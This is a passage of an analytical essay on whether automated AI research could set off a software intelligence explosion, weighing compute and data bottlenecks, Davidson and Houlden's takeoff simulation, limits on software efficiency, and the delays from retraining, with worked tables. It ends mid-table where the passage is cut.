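Forethought published this argument seven months before Gundlach and colleagues published results that weaken it. They describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers and the mixture-of-experts gain is counted as a fixed twofold. Measured software progress can therefore stay fast because training runs are growing, even if researchers are discovering less.

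Forethought's second reply is that researchers could extrapolate from small runs. Gundlach and colleagues' own work is good evidence for this, because they detected the transformer's growing advantage in three days of final experiments on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 model. Automated researchers could test every promising idea the same way, by training models at several small sizes and checking whether the idea's benefit grows with size.

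But the group already knew which design had won, and they could copy settings that others had spent years refining. Researchers testing a new idea have neither advantage, and they could easily abandon it because its benefit at small scale may be too slight to beat an older, carefully tuned method. The extrapolated gains also varied widely, which suggests that researchers may learn little from a small experiment about how large the eventual benefit will be. Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is at larger scale. Tillman cites work which found that filtering training data helps small runs but becomes counterproductive with enough computing power.

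In Forethought's November 2026 podcast, Tillman and Davidson apply this point to automated researchers with small experiment budgets. More computing power makes a scale-dependent improvement easier to notice. Tillman imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and researchers could hardly miss it. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get this help and would need better judgement instead.

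Forethought's third reply is that automated researchers could use better judgement to choose more promising ideas, design more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. This is a small survey of opinions, but it suggests that people currently waste many experiments.

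Avoiding waste can't sustain an acceleration by itself, because a company that already runs only useful experiments has no waste left to cut. Judgement would have to keep improving until researchers could predict results without running the experiments. Theory sometimes makes this possible. For example, once researchers have measured how performance depends on model size and data, they can calculate the best balance between the two for a larger model. Nobody has shown that researchers could have predicted the transformer's advantage this way.

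More broadly, Davidson doubts the economists' estimates of σ because many come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while in an SIE it would change by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. A σ of 0.7 implies that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast, which Davidson finds implausible. AI might also improve through routes that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding, and developers would choose whichever route worked best.

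Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that a shortage of experiments therefore wouldn't stop an SIE in its early stages. The formula only partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would be about 10 times faster at the bottom of that range and 32 times faster at the top. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be about 20 times faster at the bottom and 316 times faster at the top. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone would deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. That is much more extreme than an SIE as Tadepalli defines it, so the odds aren't comparable with GovAI's 49%.

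### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill proposed measuring the bottleneck directly. A company or research institute could randomly give some researchers more computing power than others and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. Random allocation would solve the main problem with the company data, in which wages, chip prices, staff numbers and training runs all changed together. Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most do, a fixed supply of chips would be a weaker constraint.

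Gundlach and colleagues have since done a small version of the second experiment, but they tested known algorithms instead of new ones, and only at scales far below the frontier. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ, but no randomised trial of computing budgets appears to have been published. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still relied on the two 2025 papers for evidence of this bottleneck. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference. Those figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

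A randomised trial could show how today's researchers cope with a smaller budget, but automated researchers might find ways of working that people haven't tried. Ho and Whitfill also point out that testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

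## Could a shortage of data prevent it?

AI developers need training data as well as chips, and people supply some of the most valuable data. Companies pay lawyers, bankers and programmers to write worked examples, set practice tasks and grade models' answers. If recent progress has come mainly from better data, automated researchers might struggle to continue it, because they couldn't produce human expertise at will.

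Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of past progress came from data. They took a public recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

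The split could differ at the frontier. The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of what the largest AI systems of early 2025 needed. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they gain more from carefully filtered text. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mostly because they made much larger training runs possible, and experiments at a small fixed size can't detect that benefit.

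### How much more data does AI need than people?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based the data objection on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), which is at least 50,000 times as much, and perhaps a million times.

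One possible explanation is that evolution did most of the human training in advance. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so the genome has room for rules about how to learn but not for much learned knowledge. Counting everything people see and hear would raise the total data a person learns from to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

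Larger models also learn more from the same data, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has parameters. But under the standard formula relating performance to scale, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data as one of the usual size. That reduction is far too small to close the gap.

Training a model in a particular skill takes a lot of data too. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times. It learns only if it sometimes succeeds, so developers first show it examples by experts. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. According to Forethought, Mercor, a company that supplies them, was reportedly earning about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, though that figure includes work below expert level.

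Patel did not conclude in June that poor sample efficiency would prevent an SIE. Even very inefficient training on a common task can be worthwhile, because a company can then use the trained model billions of times. Patel left open whether AI systems that learn this inefficiently could solve the remaining problems in AI research.

### Is AI research easy to check?

Whether a shortage of data could prevent an intelligence explosion depends partly on how easily a computer can judge the work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, contrasts mathematics and code with messier work. Checking a mathematical answer is often easier than finding one, so AI can generate many problems, keep the answers that pass and use them as training data. A decision about how to run a company can't be checked this way, and may take years to succeed or fail.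 Sceptics argue that models can't create realistic practice material for messy situations until they understand them, and can't understand them without the data.

AI research includes both kinds of work. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that AI research depends on many skills people learn through experience, such as choosing experiments, coordinating research projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has not yet been written down. Companies could turn it into training data, but Reed expects that to take months or years. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He says a shortage of human experts already limits this work.

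By November 2026, Patel had become much more optimistic about automated research. He had previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's success in mathematics, where systems have solved major problems through persistence and by combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks these strengths are even more useful in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a method works and doesn't need a deep theory of why.

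Patel (2026) also answers the data objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He argues that researchers can measure general progress by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He adds that data has improved mostly through better filtering and artificially generated text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

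Patel's evidence for this last point is the experiment with Han, which covers only pretraining. The expert examples he emphasised in June are used in later stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show that AI companies could do without them. He still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities that people have, but he no longer expects this to stop them from automating AI research.

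### Would the loop slow down once, or keep slowing?

In his September Forethought paper, Davidson replies by separating three possible shortages: too little data of a familiar kind (quantity), data that isn't good enough (quality), and no data at all on some skills (coverage). He accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers decide what to try, and companies may have to create training data for most parts of the job. The rest of his argument concerns what happens after they have created this data.

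Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem during an SIE. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so it doesn't require ever more text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. Scale-dependent algorithms are a separate problem, which Davidson attributes to fixed computing power. In September he thought they could very plausibly block an SIE, but *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that their effect is probably small.

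So far, developers have improved the quality of their data by extracting the best of what people already know or have made. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have to create superior examples itself. Davidson thinks it can, because a system can think for a long time about a problem and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. AI could also design tasks that it can't solve but whose answers it can check, as people already do. Both methods take more effort than copying an expert, so progress would slow.

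Davidson argues that the time needed to create data would not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If creating data makes every step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first.

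In the growth equation, a constant handicap of this kind lowers δ, the progress from each unit of research, but leaves r unchanged. The argument therefore depends on the handicap staying constant. At Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r = 1.2, and with λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 89% as long as the one before. If the handicap grew by more than about 12% with each doubling, progress would slow. This could happen if tasks that challenge a more capable model were increasingly hard to invent or check, but nobody has measured whether they are.

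If data instead gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the best human level, past progress already includes some of the slowdown, and r could rise once AI passes that level. Davidson considers a single drop in speed more likely.

Human data work may also make the estimates of r too high. Tadepalli counts staff at AI companies as research labour, but not the outside experts who write training examples. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on external data rose over about two years to billions of dollars a year. Tadepalli's price data cover much of the same period, so this extra human effort may explain some of the efficiency gains in those data. If so, the true efficiency returns are lower than his estimate, which is only just above one.

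Recent figures from OpenAI show no sign that training data is running out. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the prediction error of the company's models on a fixed set of text from its codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. But these figures combine the effects of data, algorithms and computing power. They also come from software, where useful data is unusually plentiful.

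Davidson also expects AI's own inventions to slow progress. Current models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented an equally important design, no such material would exist for it. An AI system that matched human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on methods that AI had invented. Davidson calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

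Adding a paper about the new design to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough, because models with poor sample efficiency need to see an idea used in many ways. AI could generate millions of examples, but this would take computing power, and models might learn less from them than from human-written ones. Better learning methods would also help, and Davidson expects them to remove the problem later in an SIE. Until then, every new design would start without human-written material, so he again expects a roughly constant handicap. He would be surprised if all the data problems together made an SIE take more than twice as long.

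A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a stronger version of the objection. Researchers in a changing field have to update their judgement from a few new results. If this requires roughly human sample efficiency, an SIE might be impossible until AI has it, in which case the feedback loop couldn't produce that efficiency. Davidson's paper gives a partial answer. Human researchers could keep doing the parts of the job that have little data. Without them, AI could compensate for its lower sample efficiency with constant checking and much longer thinking.

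If AI never learned to judge new methods, though, people would always have to do part of the work, and Tadepalli's capability condition would fail. This is the most credible way a shortage of data could prevent an SIE. Even if AI generally needs far more data than people do, that alone doesn't show that a shortage would prevent an SIE, because companies can observe AI research directly and test many of its results by computer.

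### Success in the laboratory and in the world

Automated researchers might also rapidly improve AI at research and at laboratory tests without making it much better at other work. Davidson and Tillman discuss this possibility in Forethought's November podcast, and Davidson thinks it wouldn't stop an SIE. The loop requires AI to be good at AI research, and AI companies have direct access to that work but much less access to most other jobs.

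In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this gap would be large because AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice to learn from. Programmers have published a huge amount of code, but there is no comparable record of people raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group, and higher sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

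Simulations may not make up for a shortage of data, because AI can't tell whether a simulation is realistic without outside evidence. Even coding tests can mislead. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, also doesn't exist until people act. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will require AI companies to deploy their systems widely and learn from the results.

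Davidson answers by distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both. Researchers designed the transformer for language, and it also works for images and sound. Automated researchers could therefore develop a sample-efficient learning method on mathematics and code, then test it on very different tasks, such as a complex online game or specialist accounting software. If it worked on all of them, it would probably work in a new job too.

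These examples show that learning methods can work in several fields, but AlphaZero had to play millions of games and transformers need vast amounts of data. The examples therefore don't show that a method can learn from a little messy experience in any field. Davidson regards humans as evidence that this is possible, because evolution shaped human learning for hunting and it also works for physics. Reed instead concludes that evolution produced such a good method only by testing it on a wide range of real problems.

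Lambert (2026) takes a position between them in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. This would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it would produce models of a dramatically different kind.

Even a very efficient learner would need some data from each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work, AI would have about 300 years of experience within four months. But Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, the first months of recordings wouldn't be good enough, and that many small delays like this could add up to several years.

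Companies might also refuse to share their data because it could help their competitors. Davidson suggests that an AI company could train a separate system for each client and promise not to use the data elsewhere. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of an SIE. The sceptics in Transformer's account expect the major advances to take longer, perhaps five or twenty years. The data objection is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a delay between an SIE and its wider economic effects than to think an SIE can't happen.

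## How large a jump does Forethought expect, and what would end it?

Even if shortages of experiments and data don't stop progress from accelerating, the acceleration has to end as software nears its limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate how much progress would happen before then.

Their simulation begins when an AI company deploys ASARA, so it does not estimate how likely full automation is. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that the company never pauses to understand its new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks.

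### How the simulation works

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones. Davidson and Houlden choose a definition between these extremes: ASARA replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation then repeats a few steps:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of software, three months, by the initial speed-up from ASARA. This gives the length of the first doubling.
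2. Double the level of software and add the time this took.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The next doubling is shorter if r is above one and longer if r is below one.
4. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.
5. Return to step 2.

The feedback occurs in step 3, where better software supplies more research labour. The exponent p is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubles.

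The formula comes from the growth equation, with research effort equal to L^α C^(1−α), where L is AI labour, C is experiment compute and α is labour's share. This makes r equal to λα/β, so r falls as labour's share falls. This form of research effort also fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute at one, the top of the range Davidson considers likely. If the true elasticity is lower, the simulation overstates progress.

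### What counts as a year of progress

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, and they assume that chips and software each contributed half of that progress. A year of AI progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings when software doubles every three months. Eth and Davidson's paper gives a doubling time of six months, twice as long, because Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software.

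They also equate a year of progress with a tenfold rise in "effective compute", meaning the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The two definitions don't quite match, since eight doublings of software correspond to a 16-fold rise in effective compute, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### The four parameters

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
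|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour on the pace of progress, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers guessed how many times faster overall progress would be with ASARA, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. That mean is equivalent to a tenfold speed-up in software progress alone. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times.

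In the growth model, progress becomes 15 times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5 (30^0.5). Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't cause researchers to duplicate one another's work. The median of 8 is lower than most of these estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

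The median for p is the product of the same two values, 0.6 and 0.5. Like λ in the simpler equation, p affects only how sharply the pace changes.

The median for r includes gains in capability, so Davidson and Houlden check whether r would still exceed 1 if they counted only gains in the efficiency of running a model. They start with the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because training efficiency can improve faster than running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to include techniques such as training a small model to imitate a large one. However, they don't apply the deductions for fixed hardware that they make in their main estimate. Deductions of the same proportion would reduce the range to roughly 0.4–0.85, which is below 1.

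### A median case, step by step

With every parameter at its median, the first doubling takes three eighths of a month, or about 11 days. The limit is 11 years of progress away, which is 88 doublings, so r falls by about 0.014 with each one. Working through the steps gives this path:

| Years of AI progress gained | Months since ASARA | r | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
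| 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9.2 days |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 8.6 days |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.7 days |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 13.8 days |
| 5 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 26.8 days |

The first 12 months produce about 4.4 years of progress. Software improves fastest a little before the fifth month, at about 11 times its rate before ASARA. The initial speed-up accounts for a factor of 8, and the feedback loop adds only about a third more. Progress then slows because r falls below one after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit.

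### The results, and how much of them is judgement

Davidson and Houlden run the simulation with random values for the four parameters, sampling the distance to the limit uniformly across its range and the other three uniformly on a logarithmic scale.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

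They round these figures to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The model calculates the percentages from inputs that are mostly judgements, and Davidson and Houlden say they have little faith in the exact numbers. They are more confident that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm.

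The simulation's assumptions guaranteed the last part of that conclusion. They put the furthest limit 16 years of progress away, so no run could have produced 30 years.

The chance of a very large jump also depends on where the simulation begins. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years while computing power is still growing. For this variant, Davidson and Houlden use a higher median for r (1.7) and a more distant limit (14 years), since software would start from a less advanced level. The chance of compressing three years into one is almost the same, at 59%, but the chance of compressing ten years rises to 32%. They describe this as consistent with their main result, although the 32% is nearly double the original figure.

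About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. An SIE would add a jump of that size to systems that already matched human experts at AI research. Davidson and Houlden also cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that six years of progress could take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

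The AI 2027 forecast is for faster progress than Davidson and Houlden's model suggests. By a rough calculation, the model gives about a 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion faster than the forecast's median scenario.

### Where is the limit?

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software could improve by comparing AI training first with human learning and then with the best learning they think possible. They suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. If ASARA, once trained, matches a human expert using the same computing power, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. They allow for a gap anywhere from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1 million.

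Human learning could also be much more efficient than it is. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible improvements:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10–100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3–10 times |
| Learning from better material | 3–300 times |
| Removing the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
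| Extending the differences that make some people abler than others | 3–10 times |
| Using a better learning algorithm | 3–30 times |
| Sharing information directly between copies | 3–10 times |

Some of these have a clear mechanism. For example, signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse (a connection between neurons) can adjust only in response to nearby activity, whereas a training algorithm can update a whole artificial network at once. Their sizes are mostly guesses, though, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

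Multiplying the low estimates gives almost four powers of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives fourteen. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to ten because fourteen seems too high to them and some of the gains may overlap. They then add the gap between ASARA and human learning, which puts the limit 6 to 16 powers of ten away, or 6 to 16 years of progress.

This limit concerns how capable a system developers could train with a fixed amount of computing power. They probably have much less room to reduce the computing power needed for a system of fixed ability, because no algorithm could produce an expert-level system with only the computing power of a pocket calculator.

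Nobody has measured an improvement close to this large. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI found a 100-fold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, but no examples of much larger gains over any period. Even the low estimate of six powers of ten is therefore an extrapolation. The limit isn't necessarily close, though, since researchers have had only a few years to look for improvements.

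### A honeybee's brain and a million years

The largest gain in the table depends on the Chinchilla scaling law, DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing model size and training data. The rule is to use about 20 tokens of data for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model.

Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's synapses as parameters. A person has about 10^14 synapses but learns from only about 10^9 pieces of data, assuming one piece a second for 30 years. Under the rule, a brain that size would need two million times as much data. The rule also implies that a much smaller brain with much more experience could learn to perform equally well using about 30,000 times less computing power. They think this is plausible because animals don't live for the thousands of years that so much learning would take.

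In Forethought's November podcast, Tillman doubts this estimate, which implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. According to the forum post *gpt 175bee*, a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a human.

The paper's figures do lead to a brain of about that size. Dividing 10^24 operations by 30,000 leaves about 3 × 10^19. Under the Chinchilla rule and the usual six operations per connection per piece of data, that is enough to train about 500 million connections on 10 billion pieces of data. At one piece a second, the training would last about 300 years, so Tillman's million years must depend on different assumptions.

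The size alone makes the estimate hard to believe, because the calculation treats a network smaller than GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as the equal of a human brain. The error is probably in the starting point. Under the Chinchilla law, any learner with only a billion pieces of data performs poorly, however large it is, yet people learn well from about that much. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists this gap in sample efficiency as an unexplained anomaly. The calculation therefore compares the ideal learner with something much worse than a person.

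A more basic objection, from a commenter in the forum discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, is that DeepMind derived the rule from current language models and there is no obvious reason for it to apply to brains. Davidson and Houlden concede that the brain may follow a different rule, which is partly why their range for this gain starts at only 10 times.

### What a nearer limit would change

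Without the Chinchilla-based gain, the other six improvements multiply to between three and nine powers of ten. How much this changes the final range depends on how much of the total was double counted. If Davidson and Houlden still subtracted four powers of ten from the upper figure, the limit would be about 5 to 11 years of progress away instead of 6 to 16.

The next table shows how much the limit matters in the first year after ASARA. It uses the paper's steps, with the initial speed-up and p at their medians.

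| Distance to the limit | Progress in the first year at r = 1.2 | Progress in the first year at r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 11 years | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 16 years | 5.2 years | 14.7 years |

At r = 1.2, software progress slows well before reaching the limit, so moving the limit changes the size of the jump only moderately. At r = 2.4, software gets close to its limit within the year, so the limit largely determines the size of the jump.

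Tillman's objection is therefore a bigger problem for the ten-year forecast than for the three-year one. In the original simulation, the limit is more than ten years of progress away in 60% of runs, and only those runs can compress ten years of progress into one year. If the limit were instead 5 to 11 years of progress away, only a sixth of runs could do so, and most of that sixth would probably fall short.

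How r falls also matters. Davidson and Houlden assume a steady decline but say this could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further improvements needed huge experiments, or stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics they cite, doubt that an SIE would last more than one tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about a year's worth of progress.

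### Why these percentages aren't comparable with GovAI's 49%

GovAI's figure is about whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run, starting from today's partial automation. Tadepalli's model has no initial speed-up and no limit on software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation and ask how much progress would happen in a year. Progress eventually slows in every run of their model, so no run would count as a software intelligence explosion by Tadepalli's definition if the acceleration had to last forever.

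Acceleration and a large jump can also occur separately. Suppose r starts at 1.2 but ASARA only doubles the pace of software progress, with the other parameters at their medians. Progress accelerates at first, but the first year brings only 1.1 years of progress, and no later year brings much more than 1.3. If r instead starts at 0.8 and ASARA makes software progress 32 times as fast, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet three years of progress take less than seven months.

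If software progress stays six times as fast as before, it can compress three years of AI progress into one without accelerating. About 60% of the runs start at least that fast. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial boost, but the two figures come from different parameters.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, puts the chance at more than 50%. These forecasts address a different question from Davidson and Houlden's analysis, because they depend on how soon AI can automate research, which Davidson and Houlden take as given, and they don't require the supply of chips to stay fixed.

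## How does the time taken by each round of improvement limit the speed?

In the median case of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, software at its fastest doubles about every nine days. Yet developers in 2025 needed about three months to train a leading model. The paper's simulation has no separate step for training, so better software adds to research labour immediately. The growth equation behind both organisations' work also leaves out this step.

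In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds that infinite growth is much harder to achieve if improvements arrive in rounds that each take time. Hardly anyone expects literally infinite growth, but whatever rules it out also affects how fast progress could get and how the acceleration would end.

### Does faster-than-exponential growth have to reach infinity?

With fully automated research and fixed chips, the growth equation reduces to:

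dA/dt = kA^φ

Here k is a constant and φ equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly one. If φ is any higher, growth is faster than exponential and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord shows that this result comes from the choice to raise A to a power. His counterexample is:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A. The solution is the double exponential A = A₀^(e^t).

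The table compares three growth laws. In each case A starts at 10 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year.

| Growth in A so far | Years if dA/dt is proportional to A | Years if proportional to A log A | Years if proportional to A^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 million-fold | 16.1 | 4.8 | Just under 2 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 2 |

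Ord thinks the middle law is plausible if A is the number of automated researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because researchers learn a little from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this law in 2003 because it avoids infinity. But only a narrow range of laws gives growth that is faster than exponential without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again, and duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily move growth out of the range. Ord says the possibility would hardly be worth mentioning if feedback were instantaneous.

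### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

An AI system can't help to build its successor until developers have designed, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The generation time depends on the kind of improvement. Rewriting a system's scaffolding can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

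Suppose the technology level starts at 1, the first round adds 1, and each later round adds twice as much as the one before. The level then doubles every round.

| Rounds completed | Technology level | Months if every round takes three months | Months if each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 24 | 5.98 |
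| 20 | About 1 million | 60 | Just under 6 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 6 |

If each round doubles the level of technology and takes three months, technology grows exponentially, by 16-fold every year. If the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the second pattern in 1985, imagining AI researchers that kept doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the second took one, and the times kept halving, their speed would be infinite after four years.

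If every round of improvement takes the same time, the level can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. Suppose each three-month round adds the square of the current level. From a start of 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the level stays finite because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the same rule applied continuously (dA/dt = A², with time measured in rounds), the level would become infinite after three months.

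Small gains can still produce a singularity, however, if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Adding just 1 each time would lead to infinity in six months if the first round took three months and each later round took half as long as the one before. Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to infinity. The first requirement can fail even if the length of a round falls towards zero. If the first round took three months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, a developer would complete 1,000 rounds in about 22 months and a million in about 43, but would never complete infinitely many.

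Doubling times can therefore be misleading. In the squaring example, the doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about eight days in the fifth, but each round still takes three months. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, which reaches infinity after eight months, the rounds get shorter because the model leaves out the time needed to train each new system.

### How much would training slow the loop?

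According to Eth and Davidson, the loop might never run very fast if each system could design only a somewhat better successor and each successor needed months of training. Pretraining takes most of that time, though later stages have been getting longer.

The median case from Davidson and Houlden suggests how much training time could slow progress. In this case, software doubles about nine times in the first three months after ASARA. If none of those improvements could add to research labour until a three-month training run had finished, the same formula would give only about five doublings, because research would keep getting harder while the workforce stayed the same.

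Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements, such as better prompts, better scaffolding and short fine-tuning, need little or no retraining. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to cut the next run from two months to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. In an SIE, developers would also have more reason to finish runs early, because any new system would soon be out of date.

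They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. But they accept that the question is open, because developers might not be able to keep shortening training runs while still improving their systems fast enough.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. One is a simple calculation, which assumes that software has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the loop would need two.

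The other estimate comes from a simulation that begins just after AI has taken over all AI research, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the computing power goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of software progress | Without retraining | If the first training run took 30 days | If the first training run took 100 days |
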